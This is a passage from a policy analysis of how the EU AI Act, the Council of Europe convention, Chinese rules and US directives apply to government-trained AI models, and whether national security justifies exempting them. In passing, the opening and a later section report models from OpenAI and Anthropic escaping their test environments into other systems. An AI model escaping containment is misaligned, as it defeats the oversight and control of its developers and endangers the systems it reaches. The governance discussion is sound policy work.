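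The same question arose about companies in 2026, after models from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments and into other organisations' systems. The Commission told MLex (2026) that internal use might count as market placement, depending on the case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green lawmaker who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this did not provide enough legal certainty. The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but it is unsettled whether a contained test becomes a real-world one when the model escapes. A narrow reading of the Act would benefit a government laboratory as much as it would benefit OpenAI.

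### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. They went to more than 30 AI companies around the world, MLex reported, and providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions.

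*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the escapes. According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient.

*The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, by the European Commission, describes informal talks as the first choice. If they fail, the Commission can demand information, inspect a model, require safeguards, impose fines, and have a provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. This list contradicts the technology lawyer Barry Scannell, who told MLex that the AI Office could not keep a model off the European market, but he is right that restricting a model achieves little once copies are on the internet.

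Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), inspectors may ask for a model's weights, its source code, the computers that host it and every level of access that employees have. They can make the provider switch off any logging that would show what they are testing. In an urgent case, the Commission can block a model's release before opening formal proceedings.

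When the Commission appoints an outside expert, it must consider whether the expert and the provider share ownership or management. This requirement would make it hard to use one institute of the Italian research ministry to inspect another. It is useful for public developers because a government often owns both the laboratory and the best-qualified testers.

Unlike a company, a member state can invoke Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union to withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to the essential interests of its security. The Court of Justice can review how a state uses this right, but an inspection would have stalled by then. The implementing regulation requires experts to keep sensitive material secure but does not mention security clearances, so its drafters probably did not have classified models in mind.

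### What a fine means for a ministry

The Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model under Article 101. If T is the provider's worldwide annual turnover, the maximum is

maximum fine = the larger of 0.03 × T and €15 million.

3% of turnover equals €15 million when turnover is €500 million. A company with €20 billion in turnover could face a fine of €600 million. A public institute that earned €40 million from licences would face a maximum of €15 million, because 3% of its turnover is €1.2 million.

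Article 101 does not define turnover. EU competition law normally uses the word for income from selling goods and services, which would exclude money that a parliament allocates to a ministry. A ministry with no sales would therefore have a turnover of zero and face a maximum fine of €15 million. If its annual budget were €5 billion, that fine would be 0.3% of the budget.

Springlex's *Article 99 Penalties* shows that each member state must decide how far authorities may fine its public bodies. Germany has used this kind of freedom before, in a data protection law that generally rules out fines on public authorities. But Article 99 deals with penalties that member states set, and it does not list breaches of the duties of general-purpose model providers. The European Commission's *Article 101*, the official text as of July 2026, contains no special rule for public bodies. On the most natural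 reading, Italy could protect its ministries from Italian fines under the Act but not from the Commission's.

The Commission may be unable to collect a fine directly from some public developers, because Article 299 of the same treaty makes its fines directly enforceable only against "persons other than States". A university with its own legal identity probably could not use this protection, but a ministry could argue that it is part of the Italian state. If that argument succeeded, the Commission would have to sue Italy for breaking EU law, which takes years.

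That route can lead to much larger penalties. In 2021 the Court of Justice ordered Poland to pay €1 million a day in a dispute over its system for disciplining judges. At that rate, a state would pass Article 101's fixed limit in just over two weeks. Taxpayers would pay either way, but the money would leave the national treasury, unlike a fine that one department pays another.

The AI Act treats the EU's own institutions more leniently. Under Article 100, the European Data Protection Supervisor can fine them up to €1.5 million for using AI in prohibited ways and up to €750,000 for other breaches. The lower figure is a twentieth of the fixed limit in Article 101. Article 100 refers to AI systems, so it may not cover the duties for models. If the Commission's own research centre trained a frontier-scale model, the AI Office would be its natural supervisor, but the Act defines the AI Office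 as a function of the Commission, so the Commission would in effect be regulating itself.

### The Council of Europe convention

In September 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature. Unlike the company rules, this treaty starts with governments. Each party must apply it to public authorities and to private bodies acting on their behalf, which would include the contractor at a national laboratory. For other private developers, a party can either apply the convention's duties or deal with the risks in some other way.

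The convention requires governments to make sure that AI activities respect human rights and democratic processes, that someone oversees them and that people can seek a remedy for serious harm. Governments must also identify risks, document them and, where appropriate, test a system before its first use. These duties are much broader than those in the AI Act but much less specific. The convention has no computation threshold, no deadline for reporting incidents and no fines.

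The treaty also has large exemptions. It does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, provided those activities respect international law. Research on systems not yet available for use is also exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights or democracy. A Verfassungsblog post argues that the security exemption is hard to justify because the European Convention on Human Rights has no such general exclusion. A government that used an exempt model to violate rights could still lose a case under the European Convention, but only after the harm had occurred.

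The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. By mid-2025, more than a dozen states, including the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and Switzerland, had signed it, as had the EU, but none had ratified it. China and the United Arab Emirates had not signed. A signatory agrees not to undermine the treaty, but signing does not impose the treaty's duties.

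### China's rules for services and research

China's main binding rules on generative AI are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect in August 2023. They apply to organisations and individuals that offer such services to the public in mainland China, including through an API. Since "organisations" is a broad term, a state institute that runs a public chatbot has the same duties as a company such as Alibaba.

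A provider must use lawful training data, protect users' personal information, and stop and report illegal content. If the service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, it must also carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm. Under a 2024 technical standard, providers should sample at least 1,000 test questions and get acceptable answers to at least 90% of them. The questions mostly concern political content, discrimination, privacy and accuracy, so a model with dangerous hacking abilities could still pass.

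State-backed developers go through this process. The first models that regulators cleared for public use, in August 2023, included one from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and one from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, alongside models from companies such as Baidu.

Article 2 of the measures excludes companies, universities, research institutes and similar bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. The Shanghai laboratory could therefore train a frontier-scale model for its own scientists without an assessment under these rules. A ministry that built a model only for its officials would not need the exclusion, because it would not be offering a service to the public.

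Other rules fill part of this gap. Since December 2023, trial measures on research ethics have required universities, institutes and companies to set up a review committee if their AI research involves ethically sensitive areas. Some projects, including highly autonomous decision systems that could endanger safety or health, also need a second review by outside experts. Because this duty applies to research, it can cover a model that the public never sees. But each institution appoints its own committee, and the rules set no capability thresholds.

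Two sets of rules from 2025 go further in particular areas. Since September 2025, services have had to label AI-generated content. Since November, network operators have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents. Central government departments and the bodies directly under them must tell their own department's cybersecurity office within two hours, so their reports at first stay inside the department. Most other operators have four hours to tell the provincial regulator. If an institute's model escaped and damaged a network, this rule might require a report even though the 2023 measures did not apply.

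China's amended Cybersecurity Law, which took effect in January 2026, adds a general commitment to monitor and assess the risks of AI and raises the largest fines for network operators to 10 million yuan. For government networks, the law instead relies on a higher authority to order the office at fault to correct the problem, and the officials responsible can face personal sanctions. These sanctions may deter an official more than a fine on the ministry would, but enforcement depends on superiors who may have wanted the project to move quickly. Military networks follow separate rules from the Central Military Commission.

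None of these Chinese rules uses a training-computation threshold or requires a dangerous-capability evaluation. The Shanghai laboratory's own framework is more demanding, but it is voluntary.

### One open-weight release under both systems

Apertus, the Swiss universities' model, shows how the EU rules work for a public developer outside the Union. It is below the threshold for systemic risk, and the Act exempts freely licensed models below that threshold from most documentation duties. The universities need only a copyright policy and a summary of the training data.

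Suppose that a state laboratory in Abu Dhabi trains a model with 2 × 10^25 operations and posts the weights under the same kind of free licence. Its location does not exempt it from the Act, which applies to providers in any country. Its status as a state body does not exempt it either. Article 2(4) exempts foreign public authorities only when they use AI systems under agreements on police and judicial cooperation, which implies that the Act can otherwise apply to them.

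The laboratory's best argument is that a free release is not commercial. That argument might work for a professor who posts one model, but probably not for a state institute that regularly releases models and hopes businesses will adopt them. The Commission's guidelines from July 2025 treat uploading a model to a public repository as placing it on the market, and the exemption for free licences does not cover models that pose systemic risk. The laboratory would therefore have all the duties of a company, and it would have to do most of the work before release because it could not recall the weights afterwards.

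The Act also requires a foreign provider of such a model to appoint a representative in the EU, whom the Commission can contact. If the laboratory did not respond, the Commission could fine it but might be unable to collect, because international law generally bars the seizure of property that a foreign state uses for public purposes. The Commission could also try to stop the model's distribution in Europe, but people who had already downloaded it would keep their copies.

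The laboratory could also try to avoid the Act by barring European use in its licence. Under the guidelines, the first company to build the model into a product for the EU market would then become the model's provider, and would have to assess the model's risks without having seen how it was trained.

Chinese law would treat the same release differently. The 2023 measures regulate services to the public in mainland China, and posting weights on a foreign website is probably not such a service. If the laboratory ran a chatbot for Chinese users, the internet regulator could have it blocked. If a Chinese company built a chatbot on the weights, that company would have to register the service.

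| What the Abu Dhabi laboratory does | EU AI Act | China's 2023 measures |
|---|---|---|
| Tests the model at home | No duties | No duties |
| Posts the weights for anyone to use | Full duties, if the release is commercial | Probably no duties |
| Posts the weights but bars use in the EU | Duties pass to the first company that offers the model there | Probably no duties |
| Runs a chatbot open to users in both places | Full duties | Assessment and registration, with blocking possible |

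If the laboratory were in Shanghai, EU law might apply to the release even if China's main AI rules did not. The result could still depend on who did most of the training, and Alibaba did most of it for the Shanghai laboratory's Intern-S1.

In April 2025 the AI Office proposed that anyone who used more than 3 × 10^21 operations to modify an ordinary general-purpose model should count as a provider, according to Future of Life Institute's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The laboratory used about 280 times that amount in its own stage of training. The final guidelines instead set the threshold at a third of the computation used to train the original model, and the laboratory used only about 18% as much as Alibaba had. It would therefore probably not be a provider of Intern-S1 in Europe, even though it gave the model its extra training in chemistry and biology.

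## Rules governments set for their own AI

A president or minister can impose safety rules on a government developer without a new law by ordering officials to follow them. American agencies already work under several such orders. Two memoranda from the White House budget office cover civilian AI, a presidential memorandum from June 2026 covers defence and intelligence, and a Defense Department directive covers autonomous weapons. These orders mostly apply when an agency buys AI, uses it or builds it into a weapon, and their public texts set no conditions for training a general-purpose model.

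### The budget office's memoranda

Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), issued memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), which told agencies to adopt AI faster and to control its riskier uses. It covers AI "developed, used, or acquired by or on behalf of" federal agencies, so on its face it applies to a model that a department trains itself.

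Three exclusions in the memorandum leave out most of the large models the government is likely to train. The memorandum does not cover AI inside a national security system, such as a computer network for intelligence or weapons. It does not cover AI used to carry out research, unless the research is meant to produce a particular AI application for an agency. Its definition of "agency" also excludes government-owned laboratories operated by contractors, such as Argonne and Livermore.

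The exclusion for contractor-operated laboratories may be narrower than it appears. Argonne is not an agency, but the Department of Energy is, so a model that Argonne trains at the department's request is arguably AI developed on an agency's behalf. The memorandum does not settle the question.

Suppose federal staff at a department train one large model and use it in three places. Memorandum M-25-21 covers the model when it helps officials choose between grant applications. The memorandum probably does not cover the model when chemists use it to look for battery materials, because that is research. It also does not cover a copy on a nuclear weapons network.

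Most of the safeguards apply only to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on people's rights, health or safety, or on critical infrastructure. Whether a model is high-impact therefore depends on how the agency uses it rather than on its capabilities. For example, a small model that assesses asylum claims is high-impact, but a model that could help design a pathogen is not if the agency only uses it to draft press releases. Vought's list of presumed high-impact uses does include work on hazardous chemicals and biological agents, but it covers only the agency's own use of AI for such work, even if someone else could use the same model for it.

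Before an agency deploys high-impact AI, it must test the system for its expected real-world use and write an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk. The agency must then monitor the system, train its operators, maintain suitable human oversight and, where appropriate, let people appeal harmful decisions. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put these practices in place, and they must stop any high-impact use that does not comply.

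These rules do not apply to a training run until someone plans to use the model. If a model escaped during training at a federal department, as one did at OpenAI, M-25-21 would not have required the department to have a working shutdown system beforehand or to report the escape afterwards.

Unlike company frameworks, the memorandum also encourages openness. Agencies must share their custom-made AI code, including model weights, across the government, and must publish AI code as open source where practicable. They can withhold it if release would create an identifiable risk to national security or public safety. But nothing requires agencies to test models for dangerous capabilities before release, so they might not identify the risk.

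Each agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard for a particular system if following it would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and review it every year, and the agency must publish a summary where the law allows. Small, short pilots are exempt if the officer approves them. Intelligence agencies are exempt from all the high-impact safeguards, and the Defense Department does not have to publish an inventory of its AI uses.

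The chief AI officer and OMB also check compliance. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes that the officers must ensure compliance and champion their agency's AI strategy. A White House fact sheet quoted by MeriTalk emphasizes the second task, calling them "change agents and AI advocates". Officers expected to promote AI have a reason to grant waivers generously, although having to publish the waivers restrains them somewhat.

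M-25-21 states that it governs only agencies' own use of AI and creates no rights for the public, so outsiders cannot enforce it. If an agency wrongly refuses someone a benefit, that person may be able to challenge the refusal under other laws, but not the agency's failure to write an impact assessment.

M-25-22, the companion memorandum to M-25-21, covers how agencies acquire AI, according to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*. Agencies must decide early whether a purchase is likely to involve high-impact uses, MeriTalk reports. The memorandum is of little use when an agency trains a model with its own staff. It could matter more when an agency pays a company to do the training, because the contract could then require safety tests.

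### What remains of the 2024 security memorandum

President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), from October 2024, covered the national security systems that the civilian rules leave out. A separate framework set out the detailed safeguards. It also prohibited certain uses, as the privacy group EPIC explains in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*. For example, agencies could not use AI to remove human control from actions critical to carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

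On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise*, which rescinds and replaces NSM-25 "and associated guidance". NSPM-11 does not name the framework, but the framework was the main guidance associated with NSM-25, so it was almost certainly rescinded too. Policies that individual agencies wrote under the framework may remain in force until those agencies update them, as NSPM-11 tells them to.

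In a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the administration objected that NSM-25 had slowed adoption with "ideological mandates" and made the armed forces depend on single suppliers. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption.

NSPM-11 expressly allows agencies to develop AI internally when security or the mission rules out a commercial product. It requires the AI they adopt to be tested and to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Controllability means being able to monitor a system and take corrective action. But these requirements apply to adoption, and they set no level of danger at which an agency must stop developing a model.

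Most of the detail was left to later documents. A policy on AI in national security systems, a classified annex and a new version of the weapons directive were due by 3 September 2026. A joint strategy on AI risk and standard testing methods were due by 3 October. The public record does not make clear how many of these the agencies have finished. Outsiders would not know if the classified annex contained strict rules for training.

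The policy on national security systems is supposed to be as consistent as possible with civilian rules such as M-25-21, but only "to the extent appropriate". The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM-12* is firmer about cybersecurity, and requires that cybersecurity requirements for these systems equal or exceed the civilian ones. NSPM-11 sets no such minimum for AI, so the new policy could fall well below M-25-21 and still comply.

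NSPM-11 also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This is meant to stop a company from switching off a tool that a commander is relying on during an operation, but it may also mean that a company that discovers a dangerous flaw in a military model needs permission to withdraw it. The rule followed a dispute in which Anthropic refused to remove safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the Pentagon's response as "unprecedented coercive actions".

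Commanders and agency heads are responsible for compliance, and NSPM-11 creates no rights that anyone outside the government can enforce. Its only waiver procedure concerns suppliers. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, but can make exceptions for up to a year if they report them to two of the president's advisers. The public text doesn't require incident reports. It defines "AI incident response" but doesn't use the phrase anywhere else, perhaps because the provision that uses it is in the classified annex.

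### The directive on autonomous weapons

The Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 is the strictest and narrowest of these documents. The January 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. NSPM-11 ordered a rewrite by September, but it is unclear whether the department met that deadline, so the text may already have changed.

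Most such weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces receive them. At the first review, the officials check that the design allows appropriate human judgement over the use of force and reduces the risk of failure, and that there is a plan for testing. At the second, they check the test results and whether engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. If they refuse, the department may not develop or field the weapon. This rule is the closest American counterpart to OpenAI's promise to halt development at the Critical level.

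The review would not cover most frontier models, however, because the directive excludes cyber capabilities and anything that is not a weapon system. A model that broke into foreign networks and chose its own targets would need no approval under the directive.

Approval can also come too late for a general-purpose model. Formal development starts only after engineers have matured the underlying technology and completed a preliminary design. An army laboratory could spend months training a large general-purpose model and later install it in an armed drone. The drone would need approval, but by then the most dangerous part of the model's development might be over.

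Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, including those that defend a base or ship against incoming missiles under a human operator's supervision. For others, the deputy defence secretary can waive the review if there is an urgent military need. The officials who can request a waiver are the same ones who conduct the reviews.

Congress now requires the defence secretary to report these waivers to the congressional defence committees within 30 days, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. Each report must give the reasons for the waiver, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver will last. The duty also applies to any later version of the directive, so the department cannot remove it by rewriting the directive. But if the new version requires fewer reviews, the department will need fewer waivers and so have fewer to report.

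A week after Trump ordered the rewrite, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, worried that a hurried update might shorten testing or limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force (Gallego, 2026). DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that the department has revealed little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons. This makes it hard to know how well even the old version worked, and the public cannot tell how often reviewers have refused approval. An outsider also could not easily go to court over the directive, because it is an internal instruction from the department to its staff.

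### The Energy Department's evaluation plans

Slides in *About the Genesis Mission* put the combined capacity of the Department of Energy's supercomputers, including Argonne's Aurora, at more than 4 × 10^21 low-precision operations a second. That figure probably includes machines not yet installed. A training run that sustained a tenth of that rate would reach 10^26 operations in about three days.

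The Department of Energy has said it will evaluate its models. Its April 2026 fact sheet, *Genesis Mission Models Team*, describes work on "Evaluation and Assurance". The team creates open tools and benchmarks that test whether a model is robust, scientifically valid and safe, and whether it performs well on problems unlike those in its training data. A secure repository will hold a card describing each model, along with cards for agents and datasets.

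The Transformational AI Models Consortium, made up of teams from the national laboratories, is responsible for much of the evaluation work. Slides from the Department of Energy list one team for "Model Evaluation" and another for "Safety and Security", but do not describe what either team does. A third team is called "AI Self Improvement". Its work may be harmless, such as helping a model correct its own code, but some company frameworks treat AI that speeds up AI research as a danger in its own right. The department should therefore state what limits the team works under.

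None of these documents gives a capability threshold, a rule for stopping a training run or the result of a safety test. The slides mention a "go/no go decision" about six months into the smaller research projects, but that decision is about whether a project's use of AI looks useful enough to deserve a larger grant, not whether the AI is too dangerous to continue.

The department's fact sheet describes frontier models "tuned" for the department and for its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). As with Intern-S1, tests of the original model cannot show the effect of further training, which here could include weapons data. So even if the department mostly adapts models that companies have already tested, the government would have to repeat the tests on the adapted models and decide who should run them.

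### When the tester and the builder share an employer

The Commerce Department's CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, which already test companies' models, are the obvious candidates to test their governments' models. But they would have a conflict of interest when testing a model their own government had built.

If testers found, a week before launch, that a national laboratory's new model gave real help with making nerve agents, a delay would embarrass the politicians who announced the project, whereas delaying a company's model would mainly hurt the company. Those politicians may also control the testers' budget and decide whether to publish the findings. Officials could weaken the testing without ordering anyone to change a result, by allowing less time, asking for a narrower test or never asking for one.

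The problem is less serious when the evaluator and the developer share a superior only at a high level. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which reports to the commerce secretary, while the national laboratories report to the energy secretary. Only the president oversees both, so the Commerce Department could report problems with a laboratory's model without damaging a project of its own.

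Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also promotes the British AI industry and funds public supercomputers such as Isambard-AI in Bristol. If a public laboratory trained a frontier-scale model on Isambard-AI, the same secretary of state would be responsible for both the institute that tests models and much of the project.

The American centre is formally more independent of a government developer than the British institute is, but the difference may be small in practice. The White House helps to lead the Genesis Mission, and officials at the American centre have been asked to report informally to a White House office. Most of the British institute's staff are civil servants, whom a minister cannot easily dismiss for an unwelcome finding. Both governments created these bodies by executive decision, without a law to protect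 their independence.

Some testing should stay inside government, because government testers can see classified material and sometimes know things that nobody else does. A tester has to know how to build a nuclear weapon to judge whether a model's advice on building one is correct. In the United States, most people with that knowledge work at or with the laboratories of the National Nuclear Security Administration, which are also among the most likely places for the government to train a frontier model.

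The Pentagon has a better arrangement for weapons. In 1983 Congress created a Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who reports to the defence secretary and Congress, not to the officials who develop or buy the weapons. Directive 3000.09 gives the director's office a role in judging whether autonomous weapons have passed realistic tests. An equivalent office for AI could examine a classified model and still have a legal right to report what it found. But the law protects the Pentagon office's reporting line better than its resources, and in 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff by about half.

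### Company norms and government directives compared

In most laws and frameworks, the company norms apply to a model based on what it can do or how much computation went into it. The American directives instead apply to a use, a purchase or a weapon. A federal agency may therefore have to do more than a company before using a small model to decide who gets a benefit. For example, M-25-21 gives people a chance to appeal against an AI-assisted decision, which none of the five company norms does. But the agency may have to do much less than a company before training a model that can attack a power grid.

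The table compares the public texts with the five norms, using the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09. It has no columns for M-25-22, which covers only purchases, or NSM-25, which is no longer in force. No directive fully meets any of the norms for a general-purpose model that the government trains itself.

| Company norm | M-25-21 (civilian AI) | NSPM-11 (national security) | Directive 3000.09 (weapons) | Energy Department documents |
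|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | Partly met: tests before high-impact use, focused on the intended task | Partly met: testing required, with methods left to later documents | Partly met: realistic tests, but only for weapons and not for cyber capabilities | Partly met: benchmarks include safety, but no specific dangers |
| Frontier AI framework | Partly met: agencies must stop uses that break the rules, but there are no danger levels | Absent | Partly met: no development or fielding without approval | Absent |
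| Transparency report | Partly met: public lists of uses and waivers, with exemptions for defence and intelligence | Absent | Absent | Partly met: model cards, but in a secure repository |
| Incident reporting | Absent | Absent from the public text | Absent | Absent |
| Access for outside evaluators | Absent: the reviewer works for the agency | Absent | Absent: the reviewers are defence officials | Absent |

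## Whether national security justifies an exemption

The American directives require less of government-trained models than leading companies require of their own. National security is the most serious defence of this gap. The need for secrecy can justify withholding most facts about a military model from the public, but it is a poor reason to skip safety tests or turn away inspectors with security clearances.

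### The argument for an exemption

The strongest version of the argument has four premises:

1. Publishing facts about a model helps adversaries.
2. Safety checks cause delay, and delay can cost a country a lead that its defence depends on.
3. Governments already have internal controls that companies lack.
4. Courts and outside regulators lack the expertise or the clearances to judge a secret project.

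If all four were true, applying the company rules to a secret project would endanger the country and make the model little safer.

Disclosure can harm national security. If a transparency report revealed that a government model built to attack computer networks could break into a particular kind of router, foreign engineers would know what to repair. Sometimes a government even needs to hide that a project exists. *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii* (1981) concerned 48 Navy bunkers that could hold nuclear weapons. Navy rules forbade anyone to confirm or deny that weapons were there. A lower court had ordered the Navy to publish an assessment of the environmental risks as if they were. The US Supreme Court overturned the order because Congress had let agencies withhold properly classified material.

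But governments can often publish more than they first admit. *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025), a review of a book by the law professor Ashley Deeks, gives the example of the court that supervises American foreign intelligence surveillance. Congress required officials to review the court's most significant opinions for release. The public learned from the redacted versions how certain surveillance programmes worked and whether agencies had obeyed the rules.

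The US government may be starting to withhold the kind of information about AI that it used to publish. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) cites reports that officials told CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. The centre mostly tests commercial products, which foreign governments can often buy and test for themselves.

The premise about delay is harder to dismiss. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that AI far beyond human ability would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. He also thought a comfortable lead would make the technology safer, because the leading country could use some of its extra time to make its models controllable. If so, a slow inspection could leave everyone worse off by letting a less careful rival catch up.

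How much this matters depends on how long the checks take. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes four points at which a government-run project would have to show that it was safe to continue. If each review stopped work for a week, the four would take 28 days, or about 15% of a six-month lead. That is a significant delay, but Aschenbrenner's argument depends on the leader using part of its lead for safety, and being ahead has no safety benefit if the government won't use any of that time for testing.

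An exemption based on competition alone would be hard to confine to governments, because companies fear their rivals too. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that Anthropic's policy let the company lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it. The Pentagon has also tolerated disruption for reasons it considered important enough. According to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, it spent months in 2026 replacing Anthropic's models in its classified systems because the company insisted on limits to their military use.

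A government has some reasons to be careful that a company lacks. Much of the harm from a company's accident may fall on strangers, whereas a government has to deal with damage to the whole country. This is partly why Belfield ranked a national project above a private one on safety. Some agencies also have good procedures for handling internal dissent. Hastings-Woodhouse describes how a Nuclear Regulatory Commission employee who thinks a reactor is unsafe can take the matter to a panel of three, ideally experts from outside the employee's chain of command.

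Secrecy weakens such controls. In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, Deeks warns that secrecy can encourage sloppiness and groupthink even among well-meaning officials. The controls are also easy to undo, because only the executive branch has imposed substantive rules on its own national security AI, a point Patel quotes from Deeks's book. In July 2025 Patel proposed publishing summaries of the AI inventories that President Biden's 2024 memorandum required. President Trump rescinded the memorandum eleven months later, so the inventories may no longer exist.

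Judges and legislators are badly placed to assess a secret model. Deeks writes that courts largely defer to the executive on national security, while Congress has few staff and limited expertise. In the Hawaii case, the Supreme Court called the Navy's compliance "beyond judicial scrutiny", because a trial would have exposed secrets. But the government can give security clearances to people who understand AI, and it has already let environmental inspectors into a secret air base.

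### Being safe, being checked and publishing

An exemption can remove the duty to build and run a model safely, the duty to let someone outside the project check it, or the duty to publish the results. Some legal exclusions remove all three, although the need for secrecy is mainly a reason not to publish.

The air base near Groom Lake in Nevada, popularly known as Area 51, shows how a government can protect classified information without exempting a site from its other legal obligations. In the 1990s, former workers and workers' widows sued the Air Force and the Environmental Protection Agency, alleging that the base had broken hazardous waste law. President Clinton responded with a one-year exemption, recorded in the Federal Register as *Presidential Determination on Classified Information Concerning the Air Force's Operating Location* (1995). It covered only rules that would require the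 base to reveal classified information to unauthorised people, and all other legal requirements stayed in force.

By then the EPA, a civilian agency, had inspected the base, even though the government would not describe the base's activities in public. The inspection took place between December 1994 and March 1995. According to the court opinion on Justia, Nevada officials with the right clearances could read the inspectors' report, and the judge reviewed it in private. The Air Force also signed an agreement with the EPA on how the base would comply in future.

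The episode also shows that this arrangement can be fragile. The inspection began only after the first lawsuit. ELR's *Kasza v. Browner* (1998) summarises an appeals court's later ruling that the exemption and the government's privilege to protect state secrets barred the suits. The base still had to obey the law, but the people who had complained before the inspection could no longer enforce it.

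The one-year limit did not make the exemption temporary in practice. The White House (1998) defended it as in the country's "paramount interest", and the Federal Register's *Classified Information Concerning the Air Force’s Operating Location Near Groom Lake, Nevada* (2003) shows that the president was still renewing it five years later. An expiry date forces a president to sign again, in this case publicly, but renewal can become routine.

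The Supreme Court drew a similar distinction in the Hawaii case, saying that an agency might have to consider environmental risks in its decisions even if it could publish none of its analysis. Justice Harry Blackmun, who agreed with the result but not all the reasoning, pointed out that defence regulations required officials to put secret material in annexes, where feasible, so that they could release the rest. He also thought the majority had gone too far in ruling that courts could not review the Navy's compliance. His worry applies to AI too, because a ministry that must assess its model can easily do it badly if it never has to show anyone the assessment.

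The need for secrecy is a weak reason against inspection. Anyone with access to a project could leak information, but a frontier-scale training run already needs a large cleared staff, so half a dozen inspectors would add little to the risk.

### Adapting the five norms

Hastings-Woodhouse interviewed experts on AI safety and governance about how to make a centralised American project safer. Her proposals are among the most detailed available for a government developer, and most could also apply to a smaller classified model.

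**Dangerous-capability evaluations** need the least change. She proposes testing a model at regular intervals, whenever it shows an ability on a list written in advance, and whenever its effective compute rises by a set factor. Effective compute is training computation adjusted for improvements in training methods. When she wrote, OpenAI's framework set the factor at two, Anthropic's at four and Google DeepMind's at six. If a run grows from 10^25 to 10^26 operations and the methods stay the same, testing at every doubling means three tests, at 2, 4 and 8 × 10^25, while testing at every fourfold increase means one, at 4 × 10^25.

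The testers would need clearances and should work for an organisation that neither built the model nor plans to use it. This could rule out the NSA for some models, despite its expertise. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objects that companies can neither see nor contest the agency's classified benchmark. If the NSA tested a hacking model of its own, by contrast, the developer would know the test and grade the results.

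A frontier AI framework could be secret, but the project should write it before training starts and give a copy to a body it does not control. Otherwise officials could change a threshold after seeing a result without anyone outside the project knowing. Davis Wright Tremaine similarly warns that officials could use the government's classified benchmark for company models to widen or narrow their review without public notice. Hastings-Woodhouse would set the thresholds for reporting an ability well below those for halting work, which would give leaders time to act.

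Her four checkpoints come before the main stage of training, after it, before anyone uses the model internally, and before the model gets access to more data, systems or computing power. At each one, the technical team would present a safety case to a board of civilian experts, and work would continue only if a supermajority agreed. For comparison, she cites the American standard for nuclear reactors, that a large core meltdown should be expected less than once in 10,000 years. Nobody can yet calculate a comparable figure for an advanced model, and she concludes that pauses will probably be necessary.

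Between checkpoints, any member of the technical staff could stop a run immediately through a designated colleague. Toyota lets its factory workers halt a production line in a similar way. Extending the pause would require approval from increasingly senior people, partly to limit sabotage, and the board would make the final decision.

Any stop rule is most likely to fail when a leader believes that a rival is about to win. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks a single national project could at least keep domestic companies from racing one another, but she admits that fear of foreign adversaries might lead it to tolerate some risk of catastrophe. She proposes that Congress give the board legal authority over the main decisions. That would help only if the president could not dismiss board members for voting against continuing.

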